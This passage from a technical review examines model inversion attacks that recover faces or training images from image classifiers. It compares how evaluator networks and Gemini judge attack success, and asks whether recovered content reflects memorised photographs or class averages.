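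Later attacks changed the generator, the loss or the search. Plug and Play (Struppek and co-workers, 2022) uses a ready-made generator of high-resolution faces, so an attacker can use the same one against many networks. It also replaces the usual loss, −log p, where p is the confidence in the target. As Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) explain in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, the gradient of this loss with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, which approaches zero as p approaches one, so the search can stall while the face could still be improved. LOMMA, from *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023), maximises the logit instead and uses additional models so that the picture does not merely exploit the quirks of one network. IF-GMI (2024) adjusts the values in the generator's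 intermediate layers as well as z, which widens the range of faces the generator can make.

Attackers who don't have the weights but can see the target model's confidences can train a separate network to turn its outputs back into faces. If they can see only labels, they can use the method from Kahla (2022), *Label Only Model Inversion*, which checks the labels of points on a sphere and uses them to estimate the direction of the target class's centre.

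### What the generator filters out

A generator helps partly because it restricts the search to faces. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the generator also changes the gradient.

Suppose a picture has d pixel values and z has k numbers. The generator's Jacobian, J, is a table with d rows and k columns. Each column gives the change in the picture when one number in z rises slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient that the search follows is

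∇_z a(G(z)) = Jᵀ∇ₓa

where ∇ₓa is the input gradient and Jᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of the result measures how far the input gradient agrees with one of the changes that the generator can make. If the search takes a small step of size η in this direction, the picture changes by approximately

ηJJᵀ∇ₓa

This is always a combination of the columns of J. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of the input gradient at right angles to all the columns, so that part has no effect on the picture.

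Suppose a generator makes two-pixel pictures and has one adjustable number, which brightens both pixels equally. Its Jacobian J is the single column (1, 1). If the input gradient is (5, −4), the activation would rise fastest if the first pixel became brighter and the second darker. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives 5 − 4 = 1, so the generator brightens both pixels a little. The input gradient is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which the generator can produce, and (4.5, −4.5), which it cannot. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the second part, which is nearly all of the gradient and is a contrast between neighbouring pixels, like the fine noise in unconstrained visualisations.

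Peng and colleagues measure how much of a gradient survives with an alignment score:

alignment = ‖P∇ₓa‖ / ‖∇ₓa‖

P projects the gradient onto the directions in which the generator can change the picture, and the vertical bars denote length. (JJᵀ differs from P in that it also magnifies the directions in which the generator changes the picture most.) The score is 1 if the whole gradient lies in the directions available to the generator and 0 if none of it does. In the two-pixel example, the score is about 0.71/6.40, or 0.11.

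Even a random gradient scores above zero. Its squared length is, on average, spread equally over d perpendicular directions, and the generator can change the picture along k of them. Those k directions hold k/d of the squared length on average, so the typical score is √(k/d). For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so with k = 512 the baseline is about 0.058.

Peng and colleagues found scores only slightly above the random baseline for classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Smith and colleagues measured 0.144 and 0.220 for two ordinary face recognisers. Squaring these two scores gives the share of the squared length that survives, about 2 and 5 per cent. These figures help to explain why the 2015 method fails on deep networks. Without a generator, the search also follows the other 95 per cent or more. The figures don't show whether a higher score makes a network easier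 to invert.

Peng and colleagues also found that the target network's confidence rose steadily during the search while alignment stayed low. Averaging the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the picture, much like the random shifts in feature visualisation, raised alignment and improved the attacks they tested.

The filter removes changes that the generator cannot make, but a generator trained on faces can make many faces that are not the target's. Smith and colleagues suggest that the generator may also reproduce patterns that a network associates with the target but that people cannot see. A realistic picture that the network confidently identifies as the target could therefore show the wrong person.

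### Who decides whether it is the right face?

Zhang and colleagues knew that a reconstruction might exploit peculiarities of the target network, so they required the evaluator to be a different network. Theirs was 96 per cent accurate on the people in question. Most later studies also use a separate evaluator network, trained for the same task on the same private photographs.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that such an evaluator is still too similar to the target network. They replaced it with Gemini 2.0, a Google model that processes both text and images. For each reconstruction, they gave Gemini four real photographs of the target person and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the images showed the same person. They rejudged 27 combinations of attack, network, defence and data this way. The selection below includes only undefended networks.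 FaceScrub contains photographs of 530 celebrities, and FFHQ contains 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

| Attack | Target network and private data | Generator's training data | Attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | ResNet18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet18, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet18, FaceScrub | Faces in works of art | 72.50% | 1.56% |
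| LOMMA | VGG16, CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| LOMMA | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 63.07% | 55.27% |
| KED-MI | VGG16, CelebA | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% |
| Plug and Play | ResNeSt101, dog breeds | Animal faces | 81.98% | 74.58% |

Gemini accepted fewer images than the evaluator in every row, but the gap varied widely and was largest for the high-resolution attacks on FaceScrub. When IF-GMI used a generator trained on portraits from works of art, the evaluator matched almost three quarters of the results to the right celebrity and Gemini matched almost none. For LOMMA and KED-MI on CelebA, the gap was at most about ten percentage points in these examples. It was also small for dogs, where a picture only has to show the right breed. A label-only attack on CelebA scored 80.94 per cent with the evaluator and 72.91 per cent with Gemini, so hiding the confidence scores did not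 stop the attack from recovering faces that Gemini accepted.

The evaluator also wrongly rejects some reconstructions. It rejected about 10 per cent of the VGG16 reconstructions that Gemini accepted when LOMMA's generator was trained on CelebA, and about 36 per cent when it was trained on FFHQ. Ho and colleagues attribute such errors to differences between the generated pictures and the photographs the evaluator was trained on.

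For Plug and Play on ResNet18, the evaluator accepted 94.58 per cent of the images that Gemini accepted and 90.09 per cent of those that Gemini rejected, so the two verdicts were only weakly related. Ho and colleagues take this as a failure of the evaluator, but the same pattern would appear if Gemini were answering at random. The case against attack accuracy therefore depends on how well Gemini recognises faces.

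### Checking the judge

Gemini was accurate on real FaceScrub photographs, answering yes for 93.84 per cent of pairs that showed the same person and 4.41 per cent of pairs that did not. On CelebA, it accepted 8.25 per cent of pairs that showed different people. For Plug and Play on ResNet18, the newer Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.08 per cent of the images, close to the original 28.37. Rewording the question changed the result by about three percentage points, and choosing other reference photographs changed it by less than one. ChatGPT-5 refused most questions about identity but answered accurately when the researchers removed the identity-related wording.

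A model that judges real photographs well may still misjudge reconstructions, so Ho and colleagues asked people to assess 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups. Four people looked at each image, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16 per cent of the images that people had accepted. It accepted 22.88 per cent of those they had rejected according to one table in the supplement, and 15.13 per cent according to another. The supplement does not explain the difference.

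Both figures imply that Gemini is more lenient with reconstructions than with photographs, so the true success rates may be lower still. If it accepts 95.16 per cent of good likenesses and 22.88 per cent of bad ones, an overall acceptance rate of 28.37 per cent would mean that only about 8 per cent of the images were good likenesses. With the lower error rate of 15.13 per cent, the share would be about 17 per cent. These estimates are rough because Gemini's error rates over ten mixed set-ups may not apply to this one.

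The human check also weakens the most damaging figures for the standard evaluator. When people judged the likenesses, the evaluator accepted 43.70 per cent of the bad ones, compared with 90.09 per cent when Gemini was the judge for Plug and Play on ResNet18. The mixture of set-ups and the removal of the 85 images on which people disagreed could each account for some of the difference. The evaluator still accepted two to three times as many bad likenesses as Gemini did. There is good evidence that attack accuracy is too high in these experiments, but much weaker evidence of how large the error is.

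### Why a second network makes the same mistake

Ho and colleagues explain the false matches as Type I adversarial examples, a less familiar kind in which the input looks quite different to a person but the network gives it the same label as before. A reconstruction that the target network accepts and a person rejects fits this definition, and Ho and colleagues present the match as a mathematical equivalence. The equivalence classifies the error but does not explain why a second network should make the same one.

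They gave the Plug and Play reconstructions that Gemini had rejected to the standard evaluator, an Inception-v3 network, which assigned 89.04 per cent of them to the target. As a control, they paired each of the same number of FFHQ photographs with a randomly chosen FaceScrub celebrity, and the evaluator assigned only 0.94 per cent to the chosen celebrity. With a second evaluator that had a very different architecture, the figures were 73.95 and 0.22 per cent. For another attack on CelebA, they were 97.55 per cent and zero.

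The search must have introduced something into the rejected reconstructions that makes the evaluator label them as the target. Ho and colleagues conclude that many of these images contain adversarial patterns, which often transfer between networks trained on similar data for the same task.

Partial likeness is another possible cause. The search moved each reconstruction towards the target, so a rejected face may still have the right jaw, hairline or complexion, while a randomly paired photograph usually has none of these. A few real features could be enough for an evaluator that must choose one of 530 names to pick the right one, but Gemini, which judged whether two pictures show the same person, could still reasonably reject the match. Photographs of people who resemble the target would have been a better control. If the evaluator rejected most of those but still accepted the reconstructions,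 partial likeness would be a much less plausible explanation.

### The same pictures, a different evaluator

Smith and colleagues approached the problem by training the evaluator adversarially, on images altered slightly to cause as many mistakes as possible. This training makes a network rely more on features that people can see and less on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on new photographs but that people cannot see and tiny changes can destroy.

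The researchers trained one Inception-v3 evaluator normally and another adversarially. On new FaceScrub photographs, the normal evaluator was 96.9 per cent accurate and the adversarially trained one 93.3 per cent. On CelebA, the figures were 91.2 and 83.4 per cent. Both then scored the same reconstructions, which Plug and Play had made from several ResNet-152 networks. The table gives attack accuracy as a fraction for an undefended network and for the more strongly trained of two adversarially robust ones. The last column uses FaceNet, a separate face recognition network, to measure the distance between the reconstructions and the target's real photographs, where a smaller distance means a closer match.

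| Target network | Private data | Ordinary evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | FaceScrub | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.806 |
| Adversarially trained | FaceScrub | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Undefended | CelebA | 0.459 | 0.518 | 0.852 |
| Adversarially trained | CelebA | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.887 |

On FaceScrub, the undefended network looks almost twice as leaky as the robust one with the ordinary evaluator, but less leaky with the other evaluator. IF-GMI produced the same reversal. With the ordinary evaluator, the undefended network scored 0.976 and the robust one 0.677. With the other evaluator, they scored 0.754 and 0.975.

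Smith and colleagues attribute this to the features each network uses. Reconstructions from an ordinary network may contain non-robust features, which an ordinary evaluator can detect but which have little effect on a robust one. Reconstructions from a robust network contain more visible facial structure, which the ordinary evaluator may underweight. If they are right, the standard measure overstates what ordinary networks reveal on FaceScrub and understates what robust networks reveal.

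The researchers rightly treat neither evaluator as ground truth. On FaceScrub, each evaluator gives its higher score to the network trained the same way as itself. The robust evaluator was also trained on the same task and the same private photographs as its target, an arrangement that Ho and colleagues criticise. Its score of 0.901 could therefore be too high for much the same reason as the ordinary evaluator's 0.823.

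The other results are inconclusive. Similar training cannot be the whole explanation, because on CelebA the undefended network also scored slightly higher with the robust evaluator than with the ordinary one. But the FaceNet distances do not support the robust evaluator's large gap between the two networks, since they place the undefended network's reconstructions slightly closer to the real photographs on both datasets. The more mildly trained robust network on FaceScrub, which scored 0.676 and 0.934 with the two evaluators, had the smallest distance of the three at 0.758. FaceNet is also a neural network with its own biases, so its distances are not conclusive.

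### How much of the leak is real?

Ho and colleagues write that the field has overestimated the threat, while Smith and colleagues write that standard tests underestimate it, partly because better-tuned attacks recover more. But both studies found that the score for a fixed set of pictures can change by tens of percentage points depending on the evaluator. An attack accuracy of 91 per cent is therefore not evidence that 91 per cent of the people in a dataset have had their faces exposed, and a single evaluator cannot reliably rank the privacy of networks trained in different ways.

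Small differences in the usual rankings also warrant caution. Plug and Play did 12 percentage points better against ResNet18 than against MaxViT, a newer network, by the standard measure, but about two points worse by Gemini's count.

The leak still appears real in both studies. The robust evaluator matched 46 per cent of the undefended network's reconstructions to the right person among 530, compared with about 0.2 per cent expected from guessing. Gemini accepted about 80 per cent of LOMMA's faces from one CelebA network, far more than its error rates on either photographs or reconstructions could explain. The evidence for good likenesses is weaker for Plug and Play on FaceScrub, because Gemini accepted only 28 per cent of the faces and many of those acceptances could be mistakes.

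How much this matters to the people in the photographs also depends on what the attacker needs. Gemini was used to judge whether a picture and four photographs showed the same person, whereas the workers in 2015 only had to choose the best match from a line-up. A reconstructed face with the right sex, age and hairstyle could fail the first test but pass the second, and an attacker who already has a list of suspects only needs it to pass the second. Repeating the 2015 line-up with modern reconstructions and similar-looking alternatives would measure that risk more directly than either kind of evaluator.

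## Is the recovered content memorised?

A successful inversion attack shows that a network carries information about a class. We need further evidence to conclude that the network has memorised a training photograph, because the attack could produce the same picture from what all photographs of the class have in common. Researchers have rarely measured whether inversion attacks also recover anything specific to the training photographs.

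### From a likeness to a memorised photograph

The inference from a successful attack to memorisation depends on four claims:

- The picture looks like the target.
- The likeness comes from the network and not from the attacker's generator.
- The network learned it from photographs of the target.
- The network learned more from a particular photograph than other photographs of the same class would have taught it.

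The first claim is doubtful for some attacks because the usual evaluators accept many poor likenesses. The best evidence for the second claim is the control in the previous section, where the generator scored zero without the target network.

In one of two further tests of the second claim, Wen and colleagues trained the attackers' generators on a different but similar collection, such as FFHQ faces instead of CelebA faces. The attacks became only moderately worse, and the researchers conclude that these attacks do more than fill in typical content. This is weak evidence, because a generator can learn what faces look like from any large collection of faces.

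The other test is more convincing. Wen and colleagues trained a network on faces with a black square in the bottom right corner, a pattern that networks memorise strongly. Of the four attacks they show, two clearly reproduced the square. One of these, DeepInversion, uses no outside images, so it must have got the square from the network. But many training photographs shared the square, so recovering it does not show that the network had memorised any one of them.

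The third claim needs little testing for a face recogniser, because the model can learn which face goes with a name only from photographs labelled with that name. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth claim.

### The class-average objection

Shokri et al. argued in their 2017 paper on membership inference that model inversion produces an average of a class, not a member of the training set. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) repeats the objection, describing inverted images as similar in content to some training images but not actual samples. It offers a different method for recovering actual samples. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) allows an exception for classifiers trained with only a few samples per class, where a search like Fredrikson's has recovered training examples.

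The usual reply is that an average of one person's photographs still identifies that person. Suppose each photograph combines the person's constant features with lighting and expression, which vary independently between photographs. Averaging seven aligned photographs keeps the constant features and divides the typical size of the other variation by √7, or about 2.6. The average could then be a better likeness than most of the originals.

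The objection and the reply can both be right, because the objection is about photographs and the reply is about people. Under the definition mentioned in the first section, memorisation is information about the training sample beyond what is true of the wider population. If the population is all photographs of one woman, her average face is a fact about that population, and a network can learn it without memorising anything. If the population is everybody, her face is specific to the training data. The second choice seems more relevant to privacy, because she probably cares more about whether a stranger can learn what she looks like than about which photograph revealed it.

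Some networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store a running average and variance of their activations during training. DeepInversion searches for images that reproduce those values. Wen and colleagues tested how much the stored values help by fixing them and training only the other parameters. They measured the results by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two image collections and is lower for a closer match. Fixing the values raised the distance from 235 to 312 for a network trained on 20,000 faces. DeepInversion evidently relies heavily on aggregate information, and one photograph among 20,000 has little effect on the aggregate.

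### The same search with many examples and with one

A simple mathematical case shows how the answer depends on the number of examples. Suppose that images in two equally common classes follow Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distributions with averages μ₁ and μ₀. Both classes have the same covariance, Σ, a table that records how much each pixel varies and how closely pixels vary together. The logarithm of the odds that image x belongs to class 1 is

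log [p(x | 1) / p(x | 0)] = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

The terms that contain squares of x cancel because the covariances are equal. The best possible classifier is therefore linear, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

With the squared-magnitude penalty from the first section, inversion returns w/(2λ), which is a rescaled picture of these weights.

Suppose an image has two pixels, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If the class averages differ by (1, 0.5), the formula gives w = (1, 0). The second pixel is missing from the picture even though it is brighter on average in class 1, because it adds no information about the class once we know the first. An attacker who knows Σ could instead use the penalty λxᵀΣ⁻¹x, which discourages combinations of pixel values that rarely occur together. The result is then (μ₁ − μ₀)/(2λ), which includes the second pixel. This picture better shows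 how the classes differ on average, but part of it comes from the attacker's knowledge of Σ.

No individual image appears in these formulas. Two companies could train on samples with no image in common and get nearly the same weights. With 10,000 images per class and a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel, the estimated average for each pixel is typically wrong by about 0.01. Removing one image moves its class average by about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the image and that average, so the inverted picture would look the same whether or not the image was in the sample.

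Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, show a similar pattern. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes models trained on non-overlapping sets of bedroom photographs. A model trained on 100 photographs produced combinations of patches from its training images, while one trained on 100,000 performed almost identically on training images and new ones.

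Now reduce the Gaussian sample to one image per class, x₁ and x₀. Nobody can estimate a covariance from so little data, but a linear classifier can still separate the two images. Haim and colleagues use a theorem about networks trained with very small steps until they fit all their examples. For a linear classifier without a constant term, it implies that the weights converge towards the direction of

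c₁x₁ − c₀x₀

where c₁ and c₀ are numbers that are not negative. Inversion with the squared-magnitude penalty now returns a positive of one training image laid over a negative of the other. An attacker who already had x₀ could usually narrow x₁ down to blends of x₀ and this picture, and then look for the proportions that give a realistic image. The search is the same as before and the classifier may be just as confident, but this time the picture consists entirely of training data. The class average of a single photograph is that photograph, so the class-average objection offers no reassurance here.

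### Does more memorisation mean better reconstruction?

Wen and colleagues trained six networks on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 CelebA photographs of real faces. Their estimate of Feldman's memorisation score, averaged over 1,000 photographs, fell from 1.000 for the smallest training set to 0.301 for the largest. They then used each network to reconstruct 1,000 target photographs that were in every training set. For each target, they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which of the six reconstructions looked most like it, and repeated the question five times.

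Reconstructions from the smallest training set did best. With the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, they won the majority vote for 349 targets, compared with 54 for the largest set. With PLGMI, another generator-based attack, the figures were 325 and 68. But the decline was uneven. The set of 10,000 photographs won more votes than the set of 2,000 under PLGMI, and on a Swin transformer the smallest set won only 101, compared with 435 for the set of 2,000.

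Wen and colleagues conclude that memorisation is strongly correlated with reconstruction. But the smallest set appears to have had one photograph per person and the largest about 20, so the memorisation score fell as each class average included more photographs. An attack that always returned a class average would produce much the same pattern. Wen and colleagues partly accept this explanation, noting that generator-based attacks work at the level of a class and are unlikely to match any one photograph closely when the class contains several. A better test would keep the number of photographs per person fixed and compare typical photographs with unusual ones, which have higher memorisation scores.

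### Three experiments against the memorisation account

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that memorisation does not explain why inversion succeeds. They argue instead that non-robust features explain resistance to inversion. They base their argument against memorisation on three experiments with networks trained on FaceScrub, mainly using the Plug and Play attack.

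BiDO is a defence that penalises statistical dependence between an input image and the network's internal activations, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is near zero when two sets of values are unrelated. Torp and colleagues measured it after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-152. With BiDO's usual settings, HSIC was about 74 after every block, slightly higher than the 72 or 73 of an undefended network. When they changed the settings so that HSIC in the first three blocks fell to 2.2, 1.3 and 9.3, attack accuracy was 0.815, compared with 0.780 for the usual version of BiDO and 0.882 for the undefended network. Another defence, TL-DMI, had an attack accuracy of only 0.190 although its HSIC stayed at about 72.

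In the second experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that each name covered photographs of many different people. The ResNet-152 still learned 99.6 per cent of its training labels, but it labelled only 0.1 per cent of new photographs correctly. If a photograph were left out of training, the network could only guess its label, so nearly every photograph would have a memorisation score close to one. Yet inversion failed, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.249 from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph with the same label, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the correct labels.

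The third experiment removed nearly all the pixels before training. To choose which to keep, the researchers gave each colour value of each pixel an adjustable weight, applied before the image entered a network. They trained this network on full photographs with a penalty that pushed the weights of less useful pixels to zero. They then discarded it and trained a new network on only the remaining pixel positions, which were the same in every photograph. Because less accurate networks tend to resist inversion better, they also made a control of similar accuracy by stopping an ordinary network's training early.

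| Network | Pixels deleted | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy, Plug and Play | Attack accuracy, IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, fully trained | 0% | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.987 |
| ResNet-152, stopped early | 0% | 0.917 | 0.634 | 0.886 |
| ResNet-152, pixels deleted | 97.8% | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 0% | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 0% | 0.890 | 0.620 | 0.897 |
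| ResNet-18, pixels deleted | 97.2% | 0.892 | 0.546 | 0.797 |

Deleting the pixels reduced attack accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points compared with the control. Torp and colleagues conclude that the deletion did not significantly increase privacy and that extensive exposure can persist without rote memorisation.

### Do the experiments support that conclusion?

The HSIC experiment shows that HSIC is a poor guide to exposure, which matters because BiDO is built around it. The experiment does not show what would happen if a network kept less information about its inputs, because HSIC can be low even when plenty of information remains. In the retuned network, HSIC was 1.3 after the second block but 71.8 after the last. Each block receives only the output of the one before, so the last block cannot contain information about a photograph that the second has already lost.

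HSIC measures how strongly a network's activations reflect the image it is processing, rather than whether the network has memorised that image. A network with random weights may pass on most of the detail in a photograph without having been trained on any photographs.

The class-average account predicts the result with shuffled labels. Each name covered many different people, so a search for the class could find at best a generic face. In the Gaussian example, shuffling the labels makes the two population averages equal, so the formula for w gives zero. Any remaining differences between the classes are due to chance in the training sample, and a network has to memorise them to fit the labels. A search among realistic faces is badly suited to recovering these chance differences.

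The experiment therefore shows that this kind of attack can fail on a network that has memorised its labels. A method that looks for individual examples may still recover the photographs from the weights. The result does not settle whether a successful attack on an ordinary network has recovered memorised content, because it shows only that memorisation is not enough for the attack to succeed. It does suggest that the attack mainly finds what the photographs of a class share.

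The experiment with deleted pixels bears more directly on that inference, because the attack succeeded even though the network could not have stored whole photographs. But the number of pixels is a poor measure of how much the network learned about a face. The images have 224 by 224 pixels, so the 2.2 per cent that were kept come to about 1,100, as many as in a 33 by 33 thumbnail. The selection procedure kept those positions because they helped to tell these 530 people apart. The new network could have memorised every value at those positions in every training photograph without the experiment detecting it.

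The generator can supply much of the rest. If the network encodes a dark eyebrow at one position in someone's face, a generator trained on faces will make the neighbouring pixels dark too. Torp and colleagues describe this role of the generator when they discuss mathematical privacy guarantees that limit how accurately an attacker can estimate the training data without bias, meaning without systematic error. A deleted pixel has no effect on the trained network, so no unbiased estimate of it exists, and in this sense it is perfectly protected. But an attacker who uses prior knowledge about faces makes biased estimates, and the guarantees don't cover those.

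An additional control would help to separate these explanations. The researchers could choose the same number of pixels at random, then stop training an ordinary network when it reached the same accuracy. If attack accuracy stayed close to the control's, the choice of informative positions could not explain the result. As it stands, the experiment is good evidence that a recovered face need not be a copy of a stored photograph, but much weaker evidence that the network did not memorise what it saw.

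### Training photographs against unseen ones

The measures in common use do not settle whether a network has memorised particular photographs. Wen and colleagues define an *exact* reconstruction as a set of recovered images at zero distance from the training set, and an *approximate* one as a set within some chosen distance, ε. They require the recovered set to be the same size as the training set, since an attacker who could submit every possible image would be certain to include the right ones. Two quantities then describe the result:

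distance = the average, over all recovered images, of the distance to the nearest training image

coverage = the share of training images that are nearest to at least one recovered image

An attack that returns a thousand versions of the same photograph scores poorly on coverage. Wen and colleagues tested ten attacks, and none achieved exact reconstruction. Approximate reconstruction is harder to interpret, because a recovered face may be just as close to photographs the network never saw. Coverage can also mislead. With 1,000 training photographs, the 2015 attack scored 100 per cent coverage even though its images barely resembled faces. The researchers looked for the nearest photograph within the same class, so if each class has only one photograph, that photograph is automatically the nearest.

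To settle whether the recovered content is memorised, a researcher would need to divide each person's photographs at random into two equal groups, train the model on one, run the attack, and measure the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest photograph in each group. The groups must be equal in size because a larger group is more likely to contain a close match by chance.

The expected results follow from a simple model in which each group has 20 photographs that vary independently, in many small ways, around the person's true average appearance. The unit is the average squared distance between a photograph and that true average.

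| The reconstruction is | Squared distance to the nearest training photograph | Squared distance to the nearest unseen photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The person's true average appearance | about 1 | about 1 |
| The average of the 20 training photographs | about 0.95 | about 1.05 |
| A copy of one training photograph | 0 | about 2 |

The distances in the middle row are 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n for n training photographs, because each photograph contributes to the average of its own group. A plain class average can therefore produce a small gap, while a gap close to the one in the last row would show that the attack had recovered a particular photograph. With one training photograph per person, the middle and last rows are the same. Real faces won't follow this model exactly, and two photographs from the same event could end up in different groups and make the gap smaller. A more direct test would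 be to retrain the network without a chosen photograph and check whether the reconstruction moves away from it, but this would take far more computation.

No study of face classifiers seems to have made this comparison. Torp and colleagues had most of what they needed for it, since they held out a tenth of each dataset for testing, but they measured FaceNet distances only to training photographs.

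Other work compares training data with random images rather than with new images of the same kind. Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, note that ordinary inversion often returns arbitrary images. They therefore favour images that the classifier labels confidently, that keep their labels after small changes, and that produce a small gradient with respect to the weights. These properties can help distinguish a handwritten digit from noise, but a new digit by someone outside the training set would probably have them too. An image that is "training-like" in this sense therefore need not reveal anything about a particular training example.

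The closest available comparison comes from image generators. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) took a diffusion model trained on FFHQ faces and searched for starting noise that would make it reproduce a given photograph. The targets were training photographs and faces from another collection that the model had never seen. The unseen faces had higher training loss on average, but the model reproduced some of them almost identically. The search was given the target photograph, which made it much easier than an attack on a face recogniser, but the result still shows that a near-perfect match does not prove that a photograph was in the training data.

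## When can exact training examples be recovered from weights?

Researchers have recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small classifiers trained on at most a few thousand examples. The attacks work because, under certain conditions, the trained weights equal a weighted sum of terms, one for each example in a subset of the training data. But different training sets can produce the same sum, so an attacker may find images that fit the weights perfectly but were never in the training data.

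### Weights as a sum over training examples

Haim and colleagues base their attack on the theorem used in the previous section, which concerns classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and Φ(θ; x) its single output for input x. The sign of the output is the predicted label. The theorem, which combines results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, has three main assumptions:

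- The network is *homogeneous*: multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α to some fixed power. This holds for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, as long as they have no connections that skip layers and no constant terms after the first layer.
- Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yΦ)), in infinitely small steps.
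- At some point during training, the network classifies every training example correctly.

From then on, making all the weights larger always lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Their proportions do converge, however, and the limit satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The problem asks for the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. KKT conditions are equations and inequalities that a solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies, although other points may satisfy them too. The most useful one for an attacker is

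θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here ∇_θ Φ is the gradient with respect to the weights, not the input. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero unless yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1. The equation can therefore contain information only about examples "on the margin", which the network classifies least confidently.

### From the equation to images

The attacker knows θ and wants the xᵢ. Haim and colleagues start with m candidate images made of random noise, label half of them +1 and half −1, and adjust the images and their multipliers together to minimise

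‖θ − Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ ∇_θ Φ(θ; xⱼ)‖²

The attack also penalises negative multipliers and pixel values outside the permitted range. Unlike ordinary model inversion, it searches for a set of images that together account for every weight. The attacker does not need to know the number of training examples, n, but the number of candidate images, m, should be at least 2n so that there are enough candidates with each label. Surplus candidates can take a multiplier of zero or duplicate others.

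In a test with 20 points on a circle, the search found all 20, while ordinary inversion found seven. Haim and colleagues also trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on 500 images. One network separated odd from even MNIST digits and was 88.0 per cent accurate on new images. The other separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and was 77.6 per cent accurate. The search recovered dozens of training images from each network, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable. Ordinary inversion of the same networks produced noise or blurred images typical of a class.

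The conditions favoured the attack. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes through the data and started the first layer with very small weights, which improved the results. They also ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates per network. They chose the best candidates by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker can't do.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* extended the method to several classes, other losses and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. With several classes, the difference between the correct logit and its closest competitor takes the place of Φ. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, note that weight decay leads to the same kind of equation. The reason is simple. If training minimises the total loss plus (μ/2)‖θ‖² and reaches a minimum, the gradient there is zero. For the logistic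 loss, rearranging gives the sum above with

λᵢ = 1 / [μ(1 + e^(yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ)))]

This version doesn't require a homogeneous network or infinitely long training. Every example now has some weight, but an example with yᵢΦ = 0.5 has about 56 times the weight of one with yᵢΦ = 5.

In 2024, Oz and co-workers adapted the attack to transfer learning, in which a developer trains a small classifier on the internal representations that a large pretrained network computes for each image. They first recover the representations, then turn them back into images. To identify good reconstructions without access to the originals, they group similar candidates from many runs.

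### More equations than unknowns

Haim and colleagues give an intuitive reason why the search might succeed. The sum provides one equation for each of the network's p weights, and the unknowns are the n × d pixel values of the training images plus n multipliers. Their CIFAR-10 network has about 4.07 million weights. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 500 images give about 1.54 million unknowns, and the equations outnumber them by more than two to one. With more than about 1,300 images, the unknowns would outnumber the equations.

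However, having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Consider a linear classifier without a constant term, Φ = w·x, on two-dimensional inputs. One training set contains the positive example (1, 0) and the negative example (−1, 0). Another contains the positive example (1, 1) and the negative example (−1, 1). Both sets have the same maximum-margin solution, w = (1, 0), so these weights alone do not determine which set was used.

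For the first set, both constraints require w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are (1, 0). The second set requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights are again (1, 0). The gradient of w·x with respect to w is simply x, so with multipliers of one half the sums are

½(1, 0) − ½(−1, 0) = (1, 0)

½(1, 1) − ½(−1, 1) = (1, 0)

All four examples are on the margin, and both sets satisfy every KKT condition. Someone who has only the weights cannot tell which set the classifier was trained on. Any pair (1, c) and (−1, c) gives the same weights, because the second value is the same for both classes and does not help separate them.

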